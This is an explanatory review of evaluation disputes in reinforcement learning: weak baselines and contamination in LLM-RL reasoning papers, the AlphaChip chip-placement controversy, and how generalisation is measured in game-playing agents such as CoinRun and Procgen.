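Both explanations take for granted that there was a large gain to explain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned this in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), which examined *Spurious Rewards* and six other widely shared papers. One of the others had trained a model on a single problem, and three had rewarded models for confidence in their own answers. The argument runs as follows:

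1. The papers report lower scores for the models before RL than the models' developers or independent standardised tests do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, *Spurious Rewards* gives 49.4 per cent, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3.
2. Reaching the higher scores takes no training, only ordinary choices about the answer format, the randomness of the model's word choice, the length limit and the use of worked examples in the prompt.
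3. A method that improves reasoning should at least beat these nearly free changes.
4. In several of the papers, the model after RL scores below the higher figure for the same model before RL.
5. The reported gains therefore do not establish that RL improved reasoning. It may mainly have taught the models to cope with the format of the test.

The first premise is well supported, and the problem extends beyond these seven papers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an experiment in which the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8 to 75.9 per cent on MATH-500 after RL with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues reported 41.6 per cent for the same starting model. From that score, the gain would be 34 points instead of 71.

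The causes seem to have varied between papers. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a second-hand summary of the critique, the starting model in one of the confidence papers lost marks for not following the answer format of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The critics objected to the randomness setting in the single-problem paper, which reported a rise from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In Shao and colleagues' tests, adding only the sentence about Python to the prompt raised the same model's score from 36.2 to 60.4 per cent, so a prompt could account for well over half of such a gain.

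The third premise is reasonable for claims about reasoning, though Chandak and colleagues concede that some of the comparisons are not fully fair. The developers' scores for untrained models came from prompts with worked examples, while some of the trained models were tested without them.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because it relies on comparing scores from different test set-ups. A commenter on the critique pointed out that Alibaba's report gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only 55.4 per cent with four worked examples, which made 49 per cent look believable. The critics replied that the 55.4 per cent came from the full MATH test, not the 500-problem selection, and that two other papers had also found about 64 per cent on MATH-500. The three scores therefore do not measure the same thing, and the 55.4 per cent cannot be used to decide whether 49 or 64.3 per cent is the better baseline.

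The commenter's more serious objection was that nobody had tested the models before and after RL in the same improved set-up. A better test might add 15 points to both scores, which would leave the gain unchanged, or only to the score from before RL, which would erase most of the gain. The critics agreed that retesting everything would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The commenter also suggested that the critique showed there was too little evidence for the papers' conclusions, not that the conclusions were probably wrong, and the critics did not dispute this.

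Shao and colleagues tested a model that the single-problem team had published, based on Qwen2.5-7B, and it scored 71.2 per cent on MATH-500. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with that team's method, leaving out one term of the training objective, it reached only 54.8 per cent. A team that compares its method with its own copy of a rival method can unintentionally create a weak baseline.

### The reply and what survives

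*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* (2025), by the Spurious Rewards team, addressed the differing baselines without naming the critics. The team acknowledged that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, which makes baselines hard to compare across papers. As an extreme case, they put meaningless Latin placeholder text before each question. This raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, almost as much as training with random rewards had. They maintained that their findings held across several prompts.

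The full paper gives enough data to see how much the baseline matters. After training, the model scores 70.8 per cent with random rewards and 78.5 per cent with correct ones. The next table shows these scores minus the untrained model's score under each prompt.

| Prompt for the untrained model | Score before RL (%) | Gain left for random rewards | Gain left for correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
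| Qwen default | 49.4 | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 15.0 | 22.7 |
| Prompt of Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 | 9.2 | 16.9 |
| Prompt of the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2 | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| "Let's solve this using Python." | 64.4 | 6.4 | 14.1 |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 2.0 | 9.7 |

The last row is probably too strict a baseline. The team found that other meaningless passages did not always help, so this one scores well partly because it was selected on the test itself. The two rows above it are more realistic baselines, and random rewards beat them by 6 to 8 points.

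These subtractions would mislead if the trained model also scored much higher with a better prompt. Shao and colleagues checked something close to this by repeating the training and testing with each of several prompts. The trained models reached similar scores with the default prompt, the "Math Problem:" prompt and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, although they had started as much as 14 points apart. This is evidence against the commenter's first possibility, that a better set-up would lift both scores equally. It also limits the team's claim of robustness, because the size of the gain depended heavily on the prompt.

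Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reached a similar result when they repeated the experiment. They found that Alibaba's official chat template, a standard wrapper that marks the text as a conversation, substantially lowered the untrained model's score. Without the template, the untrained model scored about as well as the models after RL. They concluded that most of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template.

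Format explains only part of the improvement. The scoring program could read 78.9 per cent of the untrained model's answers under the default prompt and 84.1 per cent under the placeholder text. Readable answers therefore rose by about 5 points, while correct answers rose by 19. The prompt must also have changed how the model worked on the problems, which fits the finding about Python code.

The critique therefore supports the conclusion that these papers overstated how much RL had added, and that their evidence could not establish better reasoning. But it does not show that RL adds nothing, since the model trained with correct rewards scored higher than every baseline in the table. Oat-Zero also gained 15 points in the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the source of the critics' preferred baseline.

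A weak baseline also doesn't affect the original finding that correct rewards raised MATH-500 scores by 7.7 points more than random ones. Both kinds of run started from the same model and used the same test, so any handicap in the starting score cancels out in the comparison. The difference estimates how much the information in the reward contributed, apart from everything else in training. A version of *Spurious Rewards* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, recommends including spurious rewards as a control in future experiments, much as a drug trial includes a placebo.

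### Contamination as a rival explanation

Even with a fair prompt, test results can be misleading if the questions or their answers were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Unlike a weak baseline, contamination can inflate scores both before and after RL. It can also create a gain if RL makes the model more likely to reproduce a memorised solution.

Wu and colleagues tested for memorised questions by giving models only the first 60 per cent of each problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems word for word and answered 53.6 per cent correctly without being given the full question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero and it answered only 2 per cent correctly. This contrast is hard to explain unless Qwen's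 training data included many MATH-500 problems.

That alone does not show that contamination caused the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues therefore built RandomCalculation, a set of randomly generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems that each took 5 steps to solve and kept 300 for testing, then did the same with 10-step problems. Because the answers often had many decimal places, the model would rarely have earned an all-or-nothing reward. They instead used a reward between 0 and 1:

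$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An exact answer earns 1, and the reward falls as the absolute and relative errors grow.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these faded on the 10-step ones. Rewarding the opposite of the correct score made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500 and that Qwen's general mathematical strength did not explain them.

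The second conclusion is too strong. RandomCalculation's problems are new to the model, but they are also a different type from those in MATH-500. Long decimal arithmetic tests careful calculation, while many MATH-500 problems require finding an approach. A habit such as setting out a solution in code might help with finding an approach but not with calculation. A stricter test would use new problems of the same type as those in MATH-500.

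The 2025 edition of the AIME comes closer, since it appeared after the models. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 exam. On the 2025 exam, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and all the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Contamination could explain this pattern, but so could the team's own interpretation, that the newer questions lie further from what the model learned before RL. The pattern could also be due to chance, because the exams have few problems.

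Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when the team changed the numbers in familiar problems, which counts against simple recall, since a memorised answer would then be wrong. But when they retold the problems as different stories, the model stopped using code. It may have learned a way of solving problems with familiar wording, something between memorising answers and general skill. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues still explain the gains by clipping and code, but they now write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

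The explanations are partly compatible. Wu and colleagues themselves use clipping to explain how random rewards could bring out memorised solutions, because such solutions consist largely of tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the parts of the network involved in this recall. However, it classifies questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before RL and right afterwards. This assumes that memory caused those gains, so the experiment cannot independently test whether it did.

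*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that contamination does not fully explain the gains from random rewards. It tested two versions of the model OLMo-2, saved at different points in its original training, on newly generated arithmetic problems whose answers they could not have memorised. Both versions learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later version had written those answers, it gained an average of 13.7 points from a starting score of 13.5 per cent, while the earlier version gained 2.9.

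Some of the paper's most striking figures are maximums. With answers written by the earlier version, one run of the later version reached 80.0 per cent, but the average gain was only 4.5 points.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, scores on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent in some runs. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23 per cent. Random tokens can hardly have taught the model mathematics, so the training probably made it better at using what it already knew in the way the instruction asked. A better prompt might have achieved part of the same gain without the training.

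## The dispute over chip layouts designed by reinforcement learning

An older and angrier dispute also centres on unequal baselines. Since 2020, Google researchers have reported that RL can lay out parts of a computer chip at least as well as human experts. Other specialists, some of them then at Google, have replied that an optimisation method from the 1980s does this better with far less computing. The dispute is hard to settle because most of Google's test cases are confidential chip designs.

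### Placing blocks one at a time

A chip contains millions of tiny logic gates, called standard cells, and often hundreds of much larger components, called macros, many of which are memory blocks. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. A poor arrangement lengthens the wires between components, which wastes power and delays signals. To measure exactly how good an arrangement is, engineers have to run commercial software that places the cells and routes the wires, which takes many hours and sometimes more than a day.

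*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) turns the task into a game with one move per macro. The software first groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the chip's surface into a grid, typically about 30 by 30. The agent then picks a grid cell for each macro, from largest to smallest. After the last macro, a separate routine positions the clusters, treating connections as springs that pull connected parts together and pushing overlapping parts apart. The agent receives a reward only after this step, so on a design with 133 macros, the first 132 moves bring no reward.

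The agent can also train on other chips before it starts on a new one, which the team calls pre-training. Older methods start from scratch on every chip, so learning from earlier chips was the main advantage Google claimed for RL.

### The proxy cost

An RL agent needs hundreds of thousands of examples, far too many to check each one with commercial software. The reward therefore comes from a quick estimate called the proxy cost, with a minus sign so that a lower cost earns more. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, worked out the details from the software that Google had released:

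$$R = W + \gamma D + \lambda C$$

$W$ stands for wirelength. For each group of points that a wire must connect, the software estimates the wire's length by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle around the points. Points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5) need a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. $W$ is the average of these estimates, divided by the width plus the height of the chip. $D$ is the average density of the fullest 10 per cent of grid cells, and $C$ is the average of the highest 5 per cent of congestion values, which measure how much of the wiring capacity is in use.

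The weights $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ differ between sources. Google's 2021 article gave 0.01 for both, the released software used 1 and 0.5, and Google engineers advised Cheng and colleagues, who work at the University of California, San Diego, to use 0.5 for both. With those weights, one of Google's layouts for a processor called BlackParrot has a proxy cost of

$$0.066 + 0.5 \times 0.755 + 0.5 \times 1.053 = 0.970$$

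Wirelength makes up only 7 per cent of this total. The formula has no term for power, or for whether signals arrive on time.

### The claim in *Nature*

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in June 2021. They wrote that it generates a layout in "under six hours", and that its layouts are "superior or comparable" to the work of human experts on every important measure, among them speed, area and power use. They reported results for five blocks of Google's AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). They also reported that RL beat simulated annealing and RePlAce, a placement program from San Diego.

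"Superior or comparable" is a more careful claim than "superhuman", the word Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) use for the same layouts in *That Chip Has Sailed*. The six hours also exclude pre-training, which took 48 hours on 20 other TPU blocks. Leaving it out is reasonable if the pre-training serves many new blocks, but someone designing only one chip would have to count it. Goldie and colleagues explain that they treat area as a fixed limit and do not optimise it, so there was little reason to expect it to improve.

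Simulated annealing, the baseline at the centre of the dispute, starts from a complete layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that improves the layout's score. Early on it also accepts many changes that worsen the score, to avoid getting stuck on a layout that no small change can improve, and it accepts fewer as the search goes on. Its results depend on the kinds of change it may make, the starting layout and how long it runs.

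In 2022 a second group at Google argued in a manuscript called "Stronger Baselines" that the *Nature* team had used a weak version of annealing. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) reports that the group allowed annealing two more kinds of change, chose better starting layouts and gave both methods equal computing time. Annealing then usually beat RL, and pre-training made little difference to the comparison. Google declined to publish the manuscript. Goldie and colleagues report that an internal committee found that the experiments did not support the manuscript's conclusions. They also say they had given the committee short scripts with which RL beat the stronger annealing. Outsiders cannot check either account on the TPU blocks.

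Google dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineer who worked on the manuscript, in 2022, and he sued for wrongful termination. He alleged fraud in the research in his court filings. In a declaration in the same case, a Google investigator stated that Chatterjee had suspected fraud but said he had no evidence of it. The lawsuit concerns his dismissal, so it cannot settle which method places macros better.

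### The San Diego tests and Google's reply

Cheng and colleagues tested Google's method on designs that other researchers could obtain. They ran Circuit Training, the software Google released in January 2022, on three processor designs, each in two manufacturing technologies. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in four of the six cases. On the two larger designs, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, human experts got better final results than Google's method.

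They also used 17 public circuits from 2004, on which the "Stronger Baselines" group had already tested Google's method. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than RL on all 17 and a shorter estimated wirelength on 16. RePlAce did even better on most of the circuits. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University, who was interviewed for *Updates Spark Uproar* in Communications of the ACM, used the team's results in a comparison across 18 chips and found that Google's method needed about 35 per cent more wire than RePlAce.

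Markov's article combined the San Diego results with those of "Stronger Baselines" and concluded that Google had not improved on existing methods. He also accused the *Nature* team of cherry-picking and misreporting. The experimental comparisons support his conclusion for the public designs but do not establish misconduct, since a weak baseline can result from poor settings or too little time.

*Nature* added a warning to the article in September 2023 while its editors investigated. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum, in which the Google team named the method AlphaChip and described steps that the article had left out. According to Goldie and colleagues, the editors chose an addendum instead of a correction because little needed correcting. Markov replied that the addendum answered none of the major concerns. Around the same time, Google released a model pre-trained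 on TPU blocks, which let outsiders test the method with that pre-training for the first time.

Nearly everyone involved has a stake in the outcome, so experiments that others can repeat are better evidence here than anyone's verdict. Andrew Kahng, who co-leads the San Diego team, helped to develop RePlAce. He also wrote the commentary that welcomed the *Nature* article, and retracted that commentary in 2023. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he did not disclose that he had co-written "Stronger Baselines". The publisher of his article has since attached an expression of concern and is investigating the article's content and disclosures. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*.

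### What the updated assessment changed

Goldie and colleagues had four main objections to the San Diego tests. The team had skipped pre-training, used too little computing, stopped training too early and chosen designs in outdated technologies. All four were reasonable, because each difference could have handicapped RL. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025, ran the comparison again with the following changes. (A collector is a process that tries out placements to gather experience for the agent.)

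| Objection | 2023 assessment | Updated assessment | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Every run began from random values | Google's pre-trained model, trained further on each design, as well as runs from scratch | Google has not released its 20 training blocks |
| Too little computing | 8 graphics processors and 26 collectors | 8 graphics processors and 256 collectors | *Nature* used 16 and 512 |
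| Training stopped early | 200 iterations | 400 iterations, with repeat attempts when a run failed | Some runs still failed |
| Old technologies | 45 and 12 nanometres | Added an academic 7-nanometre technology and Google's one public 7-nanometre design | No confidential TPU blocks |

Cheng and colleagues list no remaining gap for any of these objections. That is too generous on computing, because they still used half as much hardware as Google. They argue that this affects speed and not quality, citing a 2022 paper by Google's own team. In that paper, Google's team attributed the better results with eight processors mainly to the number of examples per update and reported that extra collectors only save time. Cheng's team matched that number of examples.

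A direct check supports them, at least on Google's public design, a version of a processor called Ariane. Their runs of the method reached a proxy cost of 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with pre-training, both lower, and so better, than Google's best published result of 0.787.

The objection about pre-training turned out to matter. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, the layout from the run trained from scratch had 47.8 metres of wire, and the pre-trained model's had 33.2. Part of that difference may be bad luck, since the older version of the software had averaged 37.9 metres from scratch over 18 runs. Pre-training also worked on a design made of four copies of Ariane, on which every attempt from scratch had failed. However, it saved little time on three versions of the ordinary Ariane, whereas Goldie and colleagues had reported that an agent without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what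 a pre-trained one achieved in 6.

The new tests also overturned one of the team's own criticisms. In 2023 the team found that Google's method produced layouts with up to 10 per cent less wire when its input included a rough layout from commercial software, a step that the *Nature* article had not mentioned. This benefit disappeared in the new tests, which agrees with what Goldie and colleagues had found on a TPU block.

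The San Diego team also improved annealing, which now runs 80 searches in parallel and, at nine points during the run, replaces all the other layouts with copies of the best eight. Google's method ran on nearly standard settings, so the tuning could look unequal, but Google had also spent two and a half years updating its software. Even the 2023 version of annealing had a lower proxy cost than the new pre-trained model in two of the three 45-nanometre cases.

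### Results on nine test cases

The updated assessment covers three designs, each in three technologies. Annealing had the best proxy cost for all six versions of Ariane and BlackParrot, and Google's method had the best for the three versions of MemPool Group, the largest design. Annealing also produced less wire than the pre-trained model in seven of the nine cases.

Google's method fared better on timing. Total negative slack adds up how late signals arrive wherever they miss their deadlines, so values closer to zero are better. Cheng and colleagues write that the pre-trained model beat annealing in six of nine cases, but their results table shows at most five, because annealing was ahead in four (two versions of MemPool Group and one each of BlackParrot and Ariane). Neither count gives either method a clear lead.

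Human experts, who took less than 12 hours per design, beat the pre-trained model on every final measure in five of the six cases with large designs. In the sixth, they lost only on standard-cell area, by less than 0.1 per cent. Cadence's commercial program used less wire than Google's method in all nine cases.

The results for the 45-nanometre BlackParrot show how far the methods can differ:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) | CPU-hours |
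|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | −1,203 | 19,068 |
| Google, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | −1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | −3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | −868 | 0.31 |
| Cadence | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | −356 | 2.64 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | −322 | – |

In the last column, one graphics processor counts as ten ordinary ones, a conversion Cheng and colleagues took from the *Nature* article. On that basis, Google's pre-trained model used 24 times as much computing as annealing, not counting the pre-training.

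Most of the nine comparisons appear to rest on one run per method, so small gaps could be due to chance. On the 12-nanometre Ariane, annealing's proxy cost was 0.692 and the pre-trained model's was 0.695. When the team repeated runs on the 7-nanometre Ariane with different seeds, the costs had a standard deviation of about 0.010 for both methods. Annealing's 0.003 lead on the 12-nanometre Ariane is therefore no evidence of a difference, but its leads of 0.09 to 0.14 on the three versions of BlackParrot are too large to be explained by such variation.

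The repeated runs also make the comparison on one design more reliable. Annealing averaged 0.898 metres of wire over ten runs, while Google's method, trained from scratch, averaged 1.008 metres over nine. The gap is many times larger than the uncertainty in either average. Annealing's average timing was also better, but only by about two standard errors. The team did not repeat the pre-trained model's runs in the same way.

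### Why a good proxy cost can mislead

In the BlackParrot table, the human experts have the worst proxy cost but the best timing, while annealing has the best proxy cost but the worst timing. An agent that learned to minimize proxy cost perfectly could therefore still produce a poor chip.

This happens because density and congestion make up more than 90 per cent of the formula's total in most of these layouts, and they penalise crowding even where the finished chip could tolerate it. Experts often accept some crowding in exchange for shorter wires. Timing depends on a few slow signal paths, and a layout can lengthen those paths while improving the averages the formula measures.

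Cheng and colleagues tested, on 30 layouts that Google's method had produced for the 7-nanometre Ariane, whether a lower proxy cost went with a better final result. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of layouts. A value of 1 means that the layout with the lower proxy cost has the better final result in every pair, and 0 means that it does in half of them. The correlation was 0.40 for wirelength, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total negative slack, a measure of timing. The layout with the lower proxy cost therefore had better timing in only about 55 per cent of pairs, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

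Goldie and colleagues objected that the 2023 version of this test included only 15 layouts, all with a cost below 0.9. The objection is fair, because leaving out poor layouts weakens any correlation, and it still applies to the updated test, which left out layouts with a cost of 1.0 or more. The proxy may well separate bad layouts from decent ones, but it gives little guidance in choosing among good layouts, which a designer must do to beat human experts. Goldie and colleagues also note that language models learn by predicting the next word, which is only loosely related to what people want from them. That is a fair defence of training on a proxy, but it does not justify using the proxy to judge the finished product.

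The problem affects more than Google's method. Cheng and colleagues list about a dozen later RL methods for macro placement whose developers did not report final chip measurements. ChiPBench, a benchmark from researchers in China, provides such measurements by taking each layout through the remaining design steps. According to Markov's summary, the researchers compared seven placement techniques on 20 circuits, seven of which contained macros. The techniques based on machine learning did worse on the final measurements than RePlAce and two other conventional optimisers. The comparison excluded Google's method because the researchers could not reproduce it, so the result applies to the wider field and is not a further test of AlphaChip.

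### What outsiders have not tested

The San Diego experiments give good evidence that Google's method does not generally beat annealing, commercial software or human experts on public designs. They cannot show how the method performed on the five TPU blocks in the *Nature* article, because Google has released neither those blocks nor the 20 used for pre-training. The method may work better on TPU blocks, especially after pre-training on similar ones.

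The two sides also disagree about whether the software is open. Goldie and colleagues call it fully open-source. But Google supplies the proxy cost calculation and the routine that places the clusters only as compiled programs, which others can run but not read. Markov adds that the code for the original annealing baseline is missing, so nobody outside Google can check how well the *Nature* team tuned it.

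Markov notes that without a list of the pre-trained model's training designs, readers cannot rule out that it was trained on a test case. Such contamination would have helped Google's method, so it cannot explain why the model lost.

The published comparison largely leaves out a newer version of the method, which uses DREAMPlace, a conventional optimiser, to place the standard-cell clusters. Goldie and colleagues recommend this version because it gives better results. Cheng and colleagues excluded it because they wanted to test the original claim, not a mixture of RL and a tool already known to work well. They ran it on three designs at a reviewer's suggestion, but the reviewers later advised against including the results, so the team put them online instead. The article therefore does not establish how Google's best current version compares with annealing.

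The evidence also conflicts on whether RL beats commercial software. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind study from May 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. RL beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. They say licence terms prevent them from publishing such comparisons. They also objected that San Diego had used commercial software newer than their own method. Cheng and colleagues then tried three versions of the Cadence program on the 7-nanometre Ariane, including two that predate the *Nature* article, and all three produced layouts with less wire than Google's method did. Both findings could be true if the TPU blocks differ enough from Ariane, but only Google can check the TPU result.

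### Layouts in production chips

Google's best evidence that the method is useful comes from its own products. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the TPU v5p, 25 in the Trillium TPU and 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor. They add that the TPU team adopted the layouts only after a long period of building trust. The chip company MediaTek has also said it extended the method for its own chips.

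Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts in uncritical parts of the chip to support its own research. He offered no evidence for this, and the suggestion fits poorly with the rising numbers. Google also has strong commercial reasons to make its TPUs efficient. Given the record, the layouts probably met the requirements of demanding products, and engineers probably found them worth using.

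Google's use of the method in production does not show that RL was the best method available. Google has published no measurements that compare its production layouts with strong annealing under equal conditions, and its engineers may value speed, convenience or easy revision as much as the last few per cent of quality. Markov himself says the method could be worthwhile for revising the same block, which chip designers do many times. The Google team's 2022 paper found that pre-training on earlier versions of a block improved the results somewhat. A tool that is good at revising familiar blocks would be useful to Google even if it did worse than annealing on an unfamiliar design.

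In 2024 several outside experts asked for results on public benchmarks. *Communications of the ACM* requested them from Google and DeepMind but did not receive any. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful independent reproduction of the *Nature* claims in a journal or conference, but at least two other academic groups had replicated their annealing results. Coverage in 2026 has mostly repeated AlphaChip's record of use in production. For example, Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* credits AlphaChip with designs for three generations of TPUs. This is evidence of adoption, but it does not show how AlphaChip compares with other methods.

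## Whether game-playing agents generalise beyond their training

Games are easier than chip design for studying how well a trained system copes with unfamiliar cases. Researchers can train an agent on one set of levels, change something, and let it play again without further training. If the agent still does well in conditions that did not occur in training, it has generalised. The strength of this evidence depends on how different the new conditions are.

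### What counts as new

CoinRun is a platform game that OpenAI researchers built to study generalisation. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the right end. A program generates each level from a seed, choosing the number of sections, their height and the obstacles at random. The program therefore defines a probability distribution over levels, and the support of that distribution is the set of levels the program can produce. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses $c$, for context, to denote whatever varies between episodes, and writes $p_{\text{train}}(c)$ and $p_{\text{eval}}(c)$ for its distributions in training and testing.

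The easiest test uses new levels from the generator that made the training levels. A harder one uses conditions that never occurred in training, such as a coin placed halfway through the level when no training level had one there. In the hardest, an adversary chooses the conditions to make the agent fail.

A common measure, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes over from other branches of machine learning, is the generalisation gap:

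$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{train}}}[J(\pi, c)] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{eval}}}[J(\pi, c)]$$

Let $J(\pi, c)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. An agent that finishes 99 per cent of its training levels and 70 per cent of new ones has a generalisation gap of 29 points. An agent that presses buttons at random has no gap, so the gap means little without both scores. If an adversary chooses the level, the relevant measure is the worst case, $\min_c J(\pi, c)$. An agent that finishes 999 levels out of 1,000 has an excellent average, but an adversary can choose the one it fails.

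CoinRun also shows why agents should be tested on levels that their training generator can't produce. The generator always puts the coin at the end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "run to the end" earn the same reward, and testing on new levels from the same generator would not reveal which one an agent had learned. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in which the agents had learned to run to the end.

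### Training and testing on the same game

Atari researchers traditionally tested an agent on the same game it had trained on, so memorised moves could be mistaken for skill. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Marlos Machado and colleagues measured how well an agent could score by memorising moves. They used a program called the Brute, which records the sequences of moves it has tried and the points they earned. It replays the best sequence so far, occasionally making a random move to look for a better sequence. After 50 million frames it averaged 6,909 points in *Asterix* and 1,432 in *Space Invaders*, about twice DQN's scores after the same amount of play. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, it managed about 1 crossing to DQN's 32.

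The team then repeated the training with one change. At every step, there was a 25 per cent chance that the agent's previous action would be repeated instead of its new choice. The Brute's scores fell to 308 in *Asterix* and 148 in *Space Invaders*. DQN's scores went from 3,501 to 3,123 and from 673 to 687, so its method evidently does not depend on memorising a fixed sequence. These random repeats have since become standard, and Toromanoff and colleagues used them in all their experiments.

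Randomly repeating an agent's actions tests whether it can cope with small disturbances. The test doesn't include new mazes or arrangements of enemies, so an agent could pass while knowing only the situations that keep recurring in one game.

### How many levels it takes

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the gap changes with the number of training levels. They trained each agent for 256 million steps on either a set of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels or an unlimited supply, then tested it on new levels from the same generator. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with a small network, the type used in DQN, and by agents with a larger one.

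| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, agents with the small network and agents with the larger one both mastered those levels but failed on a third of new ones. With thousands of training levels, the gap between their success rates on training levels and new levels nearly closed. That gap alone doesn't show how well an agent handles new levels, because it was almost the same, under 2 percentage points, for the small network trained on 16,000 levels and the larger one trained on 4,000, yet the larger one solved 8 percentage points more of the new levels.

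The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the task. In randomly generated mazes, the gap was still 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes and disappeared only at about 128,000. Cobbe and colleagues also narrowed the gap in CoinRun without adding levels. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more than any standard remedy they tried from other branches of machine learning.

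Results from one game might not apply to others, so the OpenAI team built 16 games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced them as Procgen, the benchmark Agarwal and colleagues later used to test published rankings. In almost every game, agents overfitted to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In many games, agents with more levels eventually did better even on the levels they had trained on. The team attributes this to the easy levels in a large set, which teach skills for the hard ones.

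In their most telling experiment, Cobbe and colleagues imitated Atari by giving an agent a game's levels in a fixed order. The agent moved on when it completed a level and had to start again when it failed. It became good at the first several levels, which looked like progress, but when the researchers shuffled the order, its scores showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

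Researchers can separately test whether a training method works on games its developers did not tune it for. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a competition whose organisers made four new Procgen-style games and held them back to judge the entries. A method can pass that test even if each agent it produces can play only the game it was trained on.

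### Different seeds, same puzzle

All these experiments depend on the test levels being different from the training levels. Researchers usually try to ensure this by using different seeds for training and testing, but this fails if two seeds produce the same level.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLiD*, found that different seeds often produced the same board in their own experiments with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. Their 65,535 training seeds produced only 21,495 distinct boards. The benchmark used 128 other seeds, which produced 124 distinct boards, 104 of which were also in the training pool. A reader who knew only that the seeds were separate would have assumed that the benchmark tested agents on unseen puzzles.

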